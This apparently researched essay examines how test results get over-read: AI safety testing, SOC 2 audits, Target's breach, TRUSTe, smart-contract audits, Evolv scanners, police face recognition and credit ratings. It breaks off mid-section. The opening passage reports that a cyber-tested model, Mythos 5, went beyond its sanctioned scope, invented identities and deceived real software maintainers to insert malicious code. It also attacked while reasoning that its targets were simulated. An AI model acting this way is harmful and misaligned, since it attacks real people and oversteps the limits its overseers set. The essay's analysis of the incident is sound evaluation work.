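If a model cannot carry out an attack without filters, the same model with filters almost certainly cannot either, given the same tools and effort. If it succeeds without them, the filters may still stop the attack in the public product. Passing a test with filters on gives little assurance if some customers receive the model without them, or if anyone can download it and remove them.

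The July 2026 incident at UK AISI shows how people can apply alarming results too broadly, as well as reassuring ones. During a cyber test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, UK AISI writes that the models, as it had configured them, are "not commercially available", and that it found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

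The setup differed from ordinary use in other ways besides the missing filters and open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going out of scope as the only way to solve the task. The institute also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack). Neither fact fully explains what happened, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

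Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute found one such run out of 35. Both rates come from one difficult task in an unusual setup, and UK AISI cautioned that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. The 21% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the rate for Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.

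Some of the coverage made that mistake easy to make. Semafor did not mention the disabled classifiers in its short item. It noted that the agents "were doing what was asked of them", although the institute had asked them to attack a simulated network and had never sanctioned attacks on real people. Semafor then judged the behaviour against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, and concluded that the model could break its own rules. The comparison is less direct than it looks, because Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and Mythos 5 is available only to approved organisations. It is still reasonable, because Mythos 5 is closely related to Fable 5.

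In *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold described the attack in their first sentence as the latest case of a model "going rogue". They mentioned the lowered guardrails in the second, where most readers would still see it. The technology site iTnews put "Model without safety filters" in the subheading of *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so a lack of space doesn't justify leaving the condition out. Out-Law, a legal news service, listed the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the missing instructions among the factors that may have contributed. At least one person discussing the incident online nevertheless attributed the attack to Fable.

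Other commenters drew the opposite conclusion, that unsafe behavior was to be expected because the institute had switched the safety off. This confuses the filters with the model. A classifier can block an attack, but it does not determine whether the model attempts one. The institute switched the classifier off, but it never instructed the model to invent identities and deceive a software maintainer.

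Researchers at the institute later investigated the model's reasoning by recreating the evaluation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

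The incident is therefore strong evidence that Mythos 5 will sometimes deceive and attack people to finish a task, but weak evidence about how often customers of a filtered product would see this. A single label such as "safe" or "rogue" would leave out one of these findings. The evidence about Mythos 5.1 is even weaker because the institute did not test that version before its release.

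## Security audits read as proof of security

Companies that buy software or online services usually can't inspect a supplier's security themselves, so they ask for an auditor's report. Auditors tend to define precisely what the audit covers, but customers often shorten the result to "certified", "compliant" or "audited" and apply the word to the supplier as a whole.

### From an auditor's opinion to a badge

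In the technology industry, the usual security audit document is a SOC 2 report. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of reports designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 report covers a supplier's controls, which are the rules and mechanisms that protect customers' data, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

Automation Consultants' *A Type 2 Independent Services Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2025) follows the usual order. Management first asserts in writing that it has described its system fairly and that its controls do what they should. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on that assertion. Management's description of the system comes next, followed by about fifty pages on the controls and the auditor's tests of them.

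A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The supplier largely decides which system and period to include, and whether to add subjects such as availability to security, which is compulsory. Two companies can therefore truthfully say they have a SOC 2 Type 2 report even if the reports differ in coverage. QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers security alone, for the three months from November 27, 2023 to February 26, 2024. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* (2026) covers security, availability and confidentiality for a full year.

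A SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate, though suppliers often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The supplier chooses its own controls to meet general criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. That opinion can be unfavourable, so a company whose controls failed many of the tests would still have a SOC 2 report.

The reports also restrict who may use them. OneTrust's is only for its management, its customers and others who know enough about the service to understand it. Its cover prohibits unauthorised distribution, but anyone can download it from OneTrust's website. Most outsiders see only a logo, which the AICPA lets a company display for twelve months after the date of its report, according to a notice in Automation Consultants' report. A company whose auditor tested a three-month period could therefore show the logo for four times that long. Unlike the report,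 the logo doesn't show what the auditor examined or which controls failed.

### What other security tests cover

Customers may accept several other kinds of test as proof of security, although each covers something different.

| Test | What it covers | What it usually leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls that management describes, on a date or over a period | Systems and subjects that management did not include | An auditor's opinion |
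| Penetration test | Whether hired testers can break into agreed systems in a limited time | Other systems, and attacks the testers did not try | A list of weaknesses |
| PCI DSS assessment | The part of a network that handles payment cards | The rest of the network, and later changes | Compliant or not |
| Smart-contract audit | One version of a program's source code | Passwords and keys, staff, websites and later code | A list of flaws |

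A penetration test resembles AI red-teaming, and the value of a clean result in either depends on the testers' skill. *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025) reports that auditing a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically, costs from $5,000 to more than $50,000 and takes from a few days to several months.

Of all security audits, an assessment under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) comes closest to certification. Card companies require shops that accept cards to meet the standard, and an assessor checks a fixed list of requirements and reaches a verdict. AI evaluators have no such list and reach no verdict, so a PCI DSS assessment should be safer to rely on than an AI test result.

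### Target's compliance assessment

The American retailer Target passed such an assessment shortly before one of the largest thefts of card data in American history. The security company Trustwave certified Target as compliant on September 20, 2013, according to written answers that Target's chief financial officer gave a Senate committee (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*). Intruders entered the network on November 12, less than eight weeks later. Target said it had met about 300 requirements but acknowledged that "our systems were breached" (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Testimony before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*). The intruders stole data from about 40 million payment cards, and personal details such as names and addresses for up to 70 million people. At least 12 million people were in both groups, so the Congressional Research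 Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the maximum number of affected customers at 98 million.

*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses, reconstructs the attack. The thieves stole a password from a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing. They then reached the stores' cash registers and installed software that copied card data. Target's staff did not act on urgent alerts from the company's security software.

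PCI DSS required a second login step for remote access to payment networks. Target rarely required this of small contractors, according to a former manager. The billing system was left out of the assessment because it was technically separate from the payment system, but the attackers apparently went through it to reach the registers.

It is unclear whether Target was compliant. Target's *10-Q* (2014) states that an outside assessor found the card-handling part of its network compliant in autumn 2013, but that an investigator working for the card networks later claimed it was non-compliant at the time of the breach. The assessor, Trustwave, may have missed something, Target's systems may have changed, or the investigator may have been wrong. Both sides had money at stake, because Target believed it would owe the card networks compensation only if non-compliance had contributed to the breach.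 Even if the September assessment was correct, it did not cover the contractor's security or whether staff would respond to an alert in November.

Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave on March 24, 2014. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reports that they sought at least $5 million for cancelling and reissuing cards. Digital Transactions' *Banks That Sued Trustwave and Target Have Second Thoughts and Withdraw Lawsuit* reports that they alleged Target had outsourced its security obligations to Trustwave. Trustwave denied this and said it had not monitored Target's network. Both banks withdrew about a week later without giving reasons, but kept the right to sue again. No court ruled on their claims in that case. A payments lawyer doubted that Trustwave owed the banks any duty.

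### TRUSTe and adverse selection

A label can do worse than Trustwave's verdict by marking out the less trustworthy companies. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports that researchers had long complained that TRUSTe charged up to $7,000 a year to sites that had a privacy policy, though not necessarily a good one.

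Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor, a service that rated the safety of websites, considered 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The 2009 version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that the difference remained among complex commercial sites, so it did not arise only because such sites were both riskier and more likely to buy seals. SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured somewhat different things, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still be unsafe in other ways. But a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of trustworthiness would have been misled.

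Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, which happens when an offer attracts the people the other side least wants to deal with. For example, sick people are the most eager to buy health insurance. Similarly, a dubious website gains more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust, and it can easily get one if the certifier checks little.

Suppose that untrustworthy sites are three times as likely as honest ones to apply, and that the certifier rejects a quarter of them but no honest sites. The odds that a site with a seal is untrustworthy are then 3 × 0.75, or 2.25, times the odds for all sites. This is close to the difference in Edelman's data. The certifier would have to reject two thirds of untrustworthy applicants before the seal stopped being a bad sign. The earlier calculations for AI tests left out this effect because they assumed that flawed and sound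 models were equally likely to be tested.

Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements. TRUSTe also skipped some of the checks it had promised. In November 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had told the public it reviewed certified companies every year, but had skipped more than 1,000 of those reviews between 2006 and 2013.

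### Whether audited smart contracts suffer fewer thefts

Audits can also look more effective than they are if careful companies are more willing to pay for them. Smart contracts are useful for studying the effect of audits, because thefts from them are usually public and many auditors publish their reports.

*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) compared 776 financial services that run on smart contracts. Attackers had exploited 23 of the 563 audited services (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can make an exploit about four times less likely, but they call this a rough approximation because it rests on only 56 attacked services.

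The real effect may be smaller, because the list of audits dates from June 2022, after the attacks, so services that survived had more time to get an audit than those that collapsed. Audited services may also have had better programmers. But the effect could also be larger, because services that hold more money probably attract both auditors and thieves. In a separate analysis of past attacks, Zhou and colleagues found no strong evidence that preventive measures, including audits, reduced the harm once an attack happened (p = 0.21). Audits could still make attacks rarer, even if they don't reduce the harm from those that succeed.

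In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) counted 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, of which 105, or 48%, hit projects with at least one public audit. Whether this is evidence against audits depends on how many projects have them. In the sample that Zhou and colleagues used, 73% of all services had an audit but only 41% of the attacked ones did.

Many thefts also bypass the code that auditors examine. Beyer attributes about half of all losses to attacks such as key theft, deception of staff or compromise of outside software. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by tricking the people who approved its transactions into accepting a disguised change to a contract. Auditors had examined the contract but not the screen where those people approved it.

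Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, checked whether each attack fell within the scope of an earlier audit. They found public audits for 68 of 135 incidents in the first half of 2026. In 46 of those 68, the attack went through something that no known audit had covered, such as a signing key or a website script. The attack was within an audit's scope in 20 cases, and the other two were unclear. The out-of-scope cases accounted for 94% of the money lost, or 72% without the two largest thefts. Where the attack was within scope, the closest audit had a median age of 18 months.

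These figures show how misleading the word "audited" can be. They cannot show how well audits work, as Gattermayer and colleagues acknowledge, because the dataset includes only projects that were attacked. Beyer and two of the three researchers behind the dataset also work for companies that sell audits, and audits look better if most thefts were outside their scope. Even by this count, an auditor had covered the relevant part in nearly a third of the cases.

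### The Delve allegations

In the TRUSTe and smart-contract cases, people read too much into checks that someone had at least partly carried out. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of faking such checks. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and used audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and says that some customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package.

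Delve disputes the allegations and attributes similarities between the reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain identical wording in the general sections, but not invented evidence. The allegation that Delve invented evidence remains unproven.

If the reports did follow a suspicious pattern, a single customer would have struggled to notice it, because that would have required comparing many suppliers' reports, which the limits on distribution make difficult. The word "certification" has also become common in the coverage. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, refers to "SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance certifications", although only ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, leads to a certificate.

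### Why buyers keep asking for reports

Some commentators blame customers as well as auditors. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, writes that "We've turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise". Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that buyers who see a SOC 2 badge rarely ask for the full report, and that most could not judge it if they did. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes a gap between the contents of a SOC 2 report and what happens inside the supplier. These are opinions, and Chio runs a company that could benefit from doubts about SOC 2, so they are weak evidence of how most buyers behave.

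Buyers keep asking for audit reports because requesting one takes a single email and the report is easy to file with the contract. Inspecting a supplier properly could take weeks, and a supplier with a thousand customers could not host a thousand inspections, so it makes sense for those customers to share one audit.

A SOC 2 report also helps protect the employee who asked for it. If hackers break into a supplier, that employee can show that they followed normal practice, whereas one who relied on their own judgement has to defend it, even if it was better informed. Security staff can therefore think a report is nearly worthless and still insist on having one, and the same motive can apply when a company buys an AI system. The report may not protect the employer, however. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability.

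Defenders of audits can reply that audits raise minimum standards even when customers misread them. The evidence for this is fairly good for smart contracts. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) catalogued 246 defects that one leading firm found in audits for 23 clients. Beyer's collection contains 23,818 published findings from 22 firms, including 1,439 critical ones. Attackers would never have exploited many of these flaws, but a client that fixed the critical ones was probably safer. Researchers can't easily produce a similar count for SOC 2 because most reports are confidential.

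Customers' exaggerated trust in a badge may even help pay for these improvements, since some suppliers would not buy an audit if customers valued it less. Whether this makes customers safer depends on how hard it is for a careless supplier to pass. TRUSTe (2006), replying to Edelman's first study, called its process rigorous and said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Some of those changes may have been real improvements, but Edelman still found more untrustworthy sites among those with the seal.

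## How buyers of AI systems rely on test results

Organisations that buy AI systems rely on outside tests for much the same reasons that customers of online services rely on audit reports. A school district can't read the software inside a weapons scanner, but it can cite a test by a respected outside body on the procurement form.

How much buyers could learn from their own tests depends largely on how often the system fails. If a scanner misses half of all knives, an employee who carries one through it twenty times will see about ten misses in an afternoon. If face recognition software wrongly flags one passer-by in 6,000, tens of thousands of people would have to walk past before the buyer saw even a few errors.

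A company choosing a language model can easily check whether the model summarises its contracts correctly, but not whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Government institutes test for that kind of danger. Their tests are useful to the public, but the company learns almost nothing from them about how well the model will handle its contracts. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged this in 2024 when they declined to endorse any model's suitability for any task.

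### A score of 2.84 out of 3

Evolv Technology, an American company, sells Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that uses AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. Hundreds of American schools use Evolv's scanners, as do stadiums and the Manchester Arena in England. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a report that gave Evolv Express an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv's chief executive told investors that the result was "further validation" of the company's technology. In *NCS⁴ and Evolv Express®*, Rick Abraham, the Evolv executive who managed the exercise, called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party".

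IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, Evolv had paid for the test, and neither Evolv nor NCS4 disclosed this. A draft contract lists Evolv as the "sponsor", and two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches with a list price of $10,000 each.

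Evolv also drafted the scoring criteria, and delivered the final version the day before the test in October 2021. NCS4 thought an earlier draft was short, so one of its directors suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in its demonstrations. The finished list included working LED lights and an icon for connection status. With criteria like these, a scanner can get a high average despite a serious weakness. If it earned full marks on 23 of 25 equally weighted criteria and only 1 out of 3 on each of the two about weapons, it would average 2.84 out of 3.

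The weapons results were mixed. IPVM reports that the scanner detected 53% of knives overall and never detected some types. It also did not respond to non-ferrous metals such as lead, which people can use to make pipe bombs. The evaluators recommended that Evolv be open about the weaknesses. These results and comments appeared in a private version of the report, which Evolv controlled. The public version gave only an average for weapons detection. Before publication, Evolv and NCS4 exchanged at least 14 drafts, and the report lost more than half its pages.

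NCS4 and Evolv dispute part of this account. NCS4 told IPVM that Evolv used tracked changes only to give feedback, that NCS4 did not edit individual ratings, and that the evaluators approved every change to their comments. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the scanner's audible alarm, and NCS4 refused. But NCS4 replaced another score that Evolv had considered low with "N/A", saying the evaluators had not seen enough of that feature. IPVM found that all three evaluators had rated the feature in the original draft.

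Evolv said it had never asked for changes to scores, but the request about the alarm contradicts this. Its better argument is that a public list of the knives that get through would help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold the results for particular knives, but saying publicly that the scanner often missed knives would not have helped an attacker much. Evolv offered the private report to customers and prospective customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. IPVM is a harsh critic of both organisations, but Evolv itself confirms that there was a public version and a private one.

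NCS4 also told IPVM that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation, that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", and that it does not endorse products. Yet on its website it described the programme as helping venues decide what to buy. A venue manager who accepted both statements would have had to use the report to choose a scanner without treating it as evidence that the scanner worked.

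### Schools, arenas and the British government

Buyers did not always see even the public report. The television station WCNC reports that Columbus City Schools in Ohio did not receive a copy before it bought its scanners. A district could therefore spend public money on the product without reading the best-known outside test of it. The case does not show that the score influenced the purchase, because the district may have had other reasons to choose Evolv.

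In Utica, New York, a student was stabbed after someone carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner undetected. The school district removed its scanners near the end of 2022, and the superintendent told the school board that the system did not reliably detect knives. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, the superintendent also said that an investigation had found the system "was not designed to detect knives". The private NCS4 results had indicated this weakness, and carrying a kitchen knife through the scanner twenty times would also have revealed it.

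Some venues kept the scanners after the criticism became public. *Stand By Me*, a report by the campaign group S.T.O.P. and IPVM, found that major tourist venues in New York were renting the scanners for more than 20 times the cost of comparable metal detectors. Evolv advertises that its scanners screen people quickly, and a venue that cares mainly about guns and long queues could reasonably accept some missed knives. But it can only make that choice deliberately if it knows that the scanners miss them.

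In Britain, Evolv claimed support from a government body that had not tested its product. In a press release of February 20, 2024, the company listed the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical security, among testers that had "concluded" that Evolv Express was "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons". The BBC found that the NPSA does not do this type of testing, and Evolv changed the wording after talking to the NPSA. Marion Oswald of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had already called for more independent evaluation of such systems before British venues adopted them, in BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

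By October 2025 the NPSA had a method for testing such systems, and a rival company, Thruvision, announced results from it. According to the company, the NPSA confirmed that Thruvision had followed the method and that the results accurately reflected its scanner's performance. That confirmation covers how Thruvision ran and reported the test, not whether the scanner is good enough for a particular building. The news item about the announcement is still headlined *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025).

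The US Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv on November 26, 2024, and the same day asked the court to approve a settlement the company had already signed (*Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). The legal blog Inside Global Tech reports that the agency accused Evolv of "false or unsupported claims" about how well its scanner detected weapons and ignored harmless items, and about its accuracy and cost compared with metal detectors. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the settlement bans such false claims and lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, a period that begins the month after NCS4 published its report. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

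Evolv now lists tests by a laboratory of the Department of Homeland Security, by the National Safe Skies Alliance and by Metrix NDT, a company Evolv commissioned. Authorised organisations can request the first two reports from the testers, and customers can read the third under a confidentiality agreement, but parents and visitors can see only the testers' names. Evolv also states that there is no universal standard for weapons detection, so a buyer with all three reports will still have to decide what detection rate is acceptable.

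### The Metropolitan Police and seven people

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. The Met has cited a much better test than the one Evolv used. Mansfield (2023) reported the results on behalf of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The Met and South Wales Police commissioned the study to find out how accurate their software was and whether it treated different groups equally.

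Mansfield recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies for film extras, along with some police cadets. In July and August 2022 they walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times during real operations. NPL later ran the recordings against its own watchlists. It compared the volunteers with 178,000 custody photographs to produce enough errors to study. The Met had never used a live watchlist of more than 10,000.

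The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed suspects. At the default of 0.60, the software recognised volunteers on the list 89% of the time. Mansfield estimated that with a list of 10,000 it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000.

The table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched with someone in the custody photographs. NPL tested the 0.60 threshold twice, the second time with looser settings for finding faces in the video.

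| Threshold | Asian (26% of passes) | Black (29%) | White (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60, original settings | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser settings | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The excess of Black volunteers was statistically significant at a threshold of 0.56. Mansfield found no significant difference between groups at thresholds of 0.60 and above, and recommended that police use those where possible.

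The result at the 0.60 threshold depends on at most seven wrongly matched people. Black volunteers made 29% of the passes, so at least five of the seven would have to be Black for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. If the software wrongly flagged Black people at twice the rate of everyone else, that would happen only about 15% of the time. At three times the rate, it would happen about a third of the time. Despite its 4,000 passes and enormous watchlist, the study would therefore probably have missed even a large racial bias in false alerts at this threshold.

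The choice of groups also matters. None of the seven was White, which would have happened only about 1.5% of the time if the software had been equally likely to flag everyone. Picking out this comparison after seeing the data overstates its significance, so the comparison does not prove that the software was biased. But it makes the finding of no significant difference look fragile.

Mansfield's definition of fairness also affects the conclusion. Under one of his criteria, a system performs "equitably" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Smaller studies are less likely to find significant differences, so a system is more likely to count as fair when the study is small. Another criterion, which is easier to defend, treats differences as acceptable if they hardly matter in practice. Using stored photographs and a typical Met watchlist, Mansfield estimated that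 at a threshold of 0.60 the software would wrongly flag about one in 4,300 Black men, one in 4,700 Black women and one in 4,600 Asian men. For White people and Asian women, the estimate was below one in 10,000. The first three groups therefore face at least twice the risk, but the risk to any one person walking past is small in every group.

### From "not significant" to "eliminated"

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page calls the NPL report "impartial, scientifically underpinned and evidence-based". This is fair, and the page links to the full report. Other summaries went further. ID Tech's *Does LFR Have a Racial Bias?* correctly reported no statistically significant difference at the Met's settings, then added, "in other words, bias was eliminated from the system". In a letter published by a parliamentary committee, the UK government wrote that face recognition could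 "effectively eliminate bias in identification in the near future", as NPL's testing had "demonstrated". NPL had tested one company's software and had not tried to predict how the technology would perform in future.

Findings about other groups also disappeared. According to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, the software has settings at which its performance does not differ significantly between demographic groups. But at a setting of 0.60, it recognised 84% of volunteers under 21 and 93% of those over 42, and each rate differed significantly from that of the other volunteers. Mansfield attributed part of the age effect to crowding, because most of the youngest volunteers were cadets, who all came on the busiest day, when taller people could block the camera's view of them. The software recognised 83% of Black women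 and 90% of everyone else, a difference that narrowly missed the 0.05 cutoff for significance (p = 0.051). When the software fails to recognise someone, the police miss a person on the watchlist, which does less harm to innocent passers-by than a false alert.

In Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, objects that the Met's "decisive conclusions" rest on "just seven false matches". (Seven people set off twelve false alerts between them.) Fussey also claims that the study did not assess false matches at 0.64, the threshold the Met uses, but as the article notes, NPL did test that threshold and recorded none. By the rule of three, no false matches in 4,000 passes against NPL's large list is compatible with a false alert rate of up to about one in 24,000 against a list of 10,000. That is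 reassuring about how often the software makes mistakes, but with no errors to compare, the study could not show whether the remaining mistakes fall equally on different groups.

Mansfield was careful about the test's limits when giving evidence to Parliament. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* quotes Mansfield as saying that the system "starts showing a bias" against Black people at low thresholds, and as believing that the police did not use those thresholds. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed the test as independent scrutiny but still saw a need for oversight.

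The Met has also cited NIST, which tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. The Met writes on its web page that it already "knew" from NIST's tests that its software used a "high performing algorithm". It still commissioned NPL to test the software on the street. In Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on the technology, describes NIST's testing as helpful but limited because it does not include operational scenarios. A buyer who relied on a NIST ranking alone would know how an algorithm performed on NIST's images, but not how it would perform with sunglasses, crowds and a badly placed camera.

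### What happened on the street

Police use of the system has since provided evidence that no trial could. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* covers the Met's report for the year to September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests after deployments, and recorded ten false alerts, or about one in 300,000 scans. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. The false alert rate is much lower than NPL estimated for a threshold of 0.60, which supports the Met's decision to use a stricter one.

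Eight of the ten people were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance was significant depends on who walked past the cameras. Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, though the Met has often used the cameras in places with a higher share, such as Croydon. By a standard test, eight out of ten would be a significant excess unless roughly 45% or more of the people scanned were Black. The Met may have used a different baseline, such as the make-up of its watchlists, because a passer-by is more likely to set off a false alert if the list contains many similar faces. That could mean the algorithm was not at fault, but the false alerts would still affect mainly Black Londoners.

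The Met is right that ten cases are too few for firm conclusions. The same caution applies to the seven people in the NPL study, whose small number counted in the software's favour.

In October 2025 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested another system, the Cognitec software that British police use to search the national database for people in stored images, and found bias. In the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police leaders acknowledge "the identified bias" but say that their training and procedures protect the public from it. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. DIGIT reports that the data protection regulator was disappointed not to have heard about the problem earlier, and that police and crime commissioners said known harm had been avoided "more by luck than design". The finding shows that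 NPL's methods can detect bias when a system makes enough errors, and why the government could not generalise from one company's software to face recognition as a whole.

The National Physical Laboratory (2026) used the same 2022 recordings to test Corsight Apollo 4, another live system. Reusing them makes the two live systems easier to compare, but any system that makes only a handful of errors on these volunteers will leave the same doubt about bias. Field studies can help. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police suspended its live cameras after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities.

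### The brother on the watchlist

In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. An average error rate doesn't show the risk to someone whose close relative is on the list. The NPL study included one pair of identical twins, whose faces scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, above every threshold in the live test. The software named the right twin each time, but both were on the list. If only one had been, the other would probably have set off a false alert.

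Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. In April 2026 the High Court of Justice ruled for the Met in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges decided whether the policy gave officers too much discretion about where and against whom to use the cameras. They said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology, and refused to admit expert reports about its reach and effectiveness. The claimants had not argued that the Met breached its legal duty to consider equality, and according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the court remarked that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The ruling is therefore not a finding that the software is unbiased, and neither was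 the NPL study.

SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met plans to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The plan follows a pilot in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. A camera's position can change the results, as NPL found in Cardiff. Extreme heat disabled the original cameras there, and the replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles, so the software recognised significantly fewer volunteers until NPL adjusted its settings. The police can also change the threshold, because no law or formal policy fixes it. Chiswick has suggested lowering it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack, which could take the system into the range where NPL found a significant racial imbalance.

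## Credit ratings written into financial regulation

The Metropolitan Police could decide how much weight to give NPL's study because no law governed how it used the result. From the 1930s, financial regulators took that decision away from many bond buyers by writing credit ratings into the rules for banks, brokers and investment funds, even though the agencies that issue the ratings describe them as opinions.

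### What a rating is

A credit rating is a private company's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down to D, for debts in default. Moody's writes its top grade as Aaa. Grades of BBB and above count as "investment grade". John Moody introduced ratings for railroad bonds in 1909, and for decades investors paid for them by buying the rating agencies' manuals. Since about 1970 the borrower, called the issuer, has usually paid.

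The agencies consistently say that a rating is not a recommendation to buy, sell or hold anything. This is accurate in the narrow sense that a rating does not account for price. Even a very safe bond can be a poor purchase if it costs too much.

Ratings do contain information. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy cites a study of bonds from 1900 to 1943. In that study, 10% of the bonds Moody's rated Aaa defaulted, compared with over 40% of those it rated Ba, just below investment grade.

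### How an opinion became a permit

In 1930 the Federal Reserve Banks began using ratings to examine their member banks' bonds. An official in New York devised a way to use ratings to give a bank's portfolio a single "desirability" number. The first formal rule came in September 1931, when falling bond prices threatened many banks. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let those banks value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but required them to record part of the loss on lower-rated bonds.

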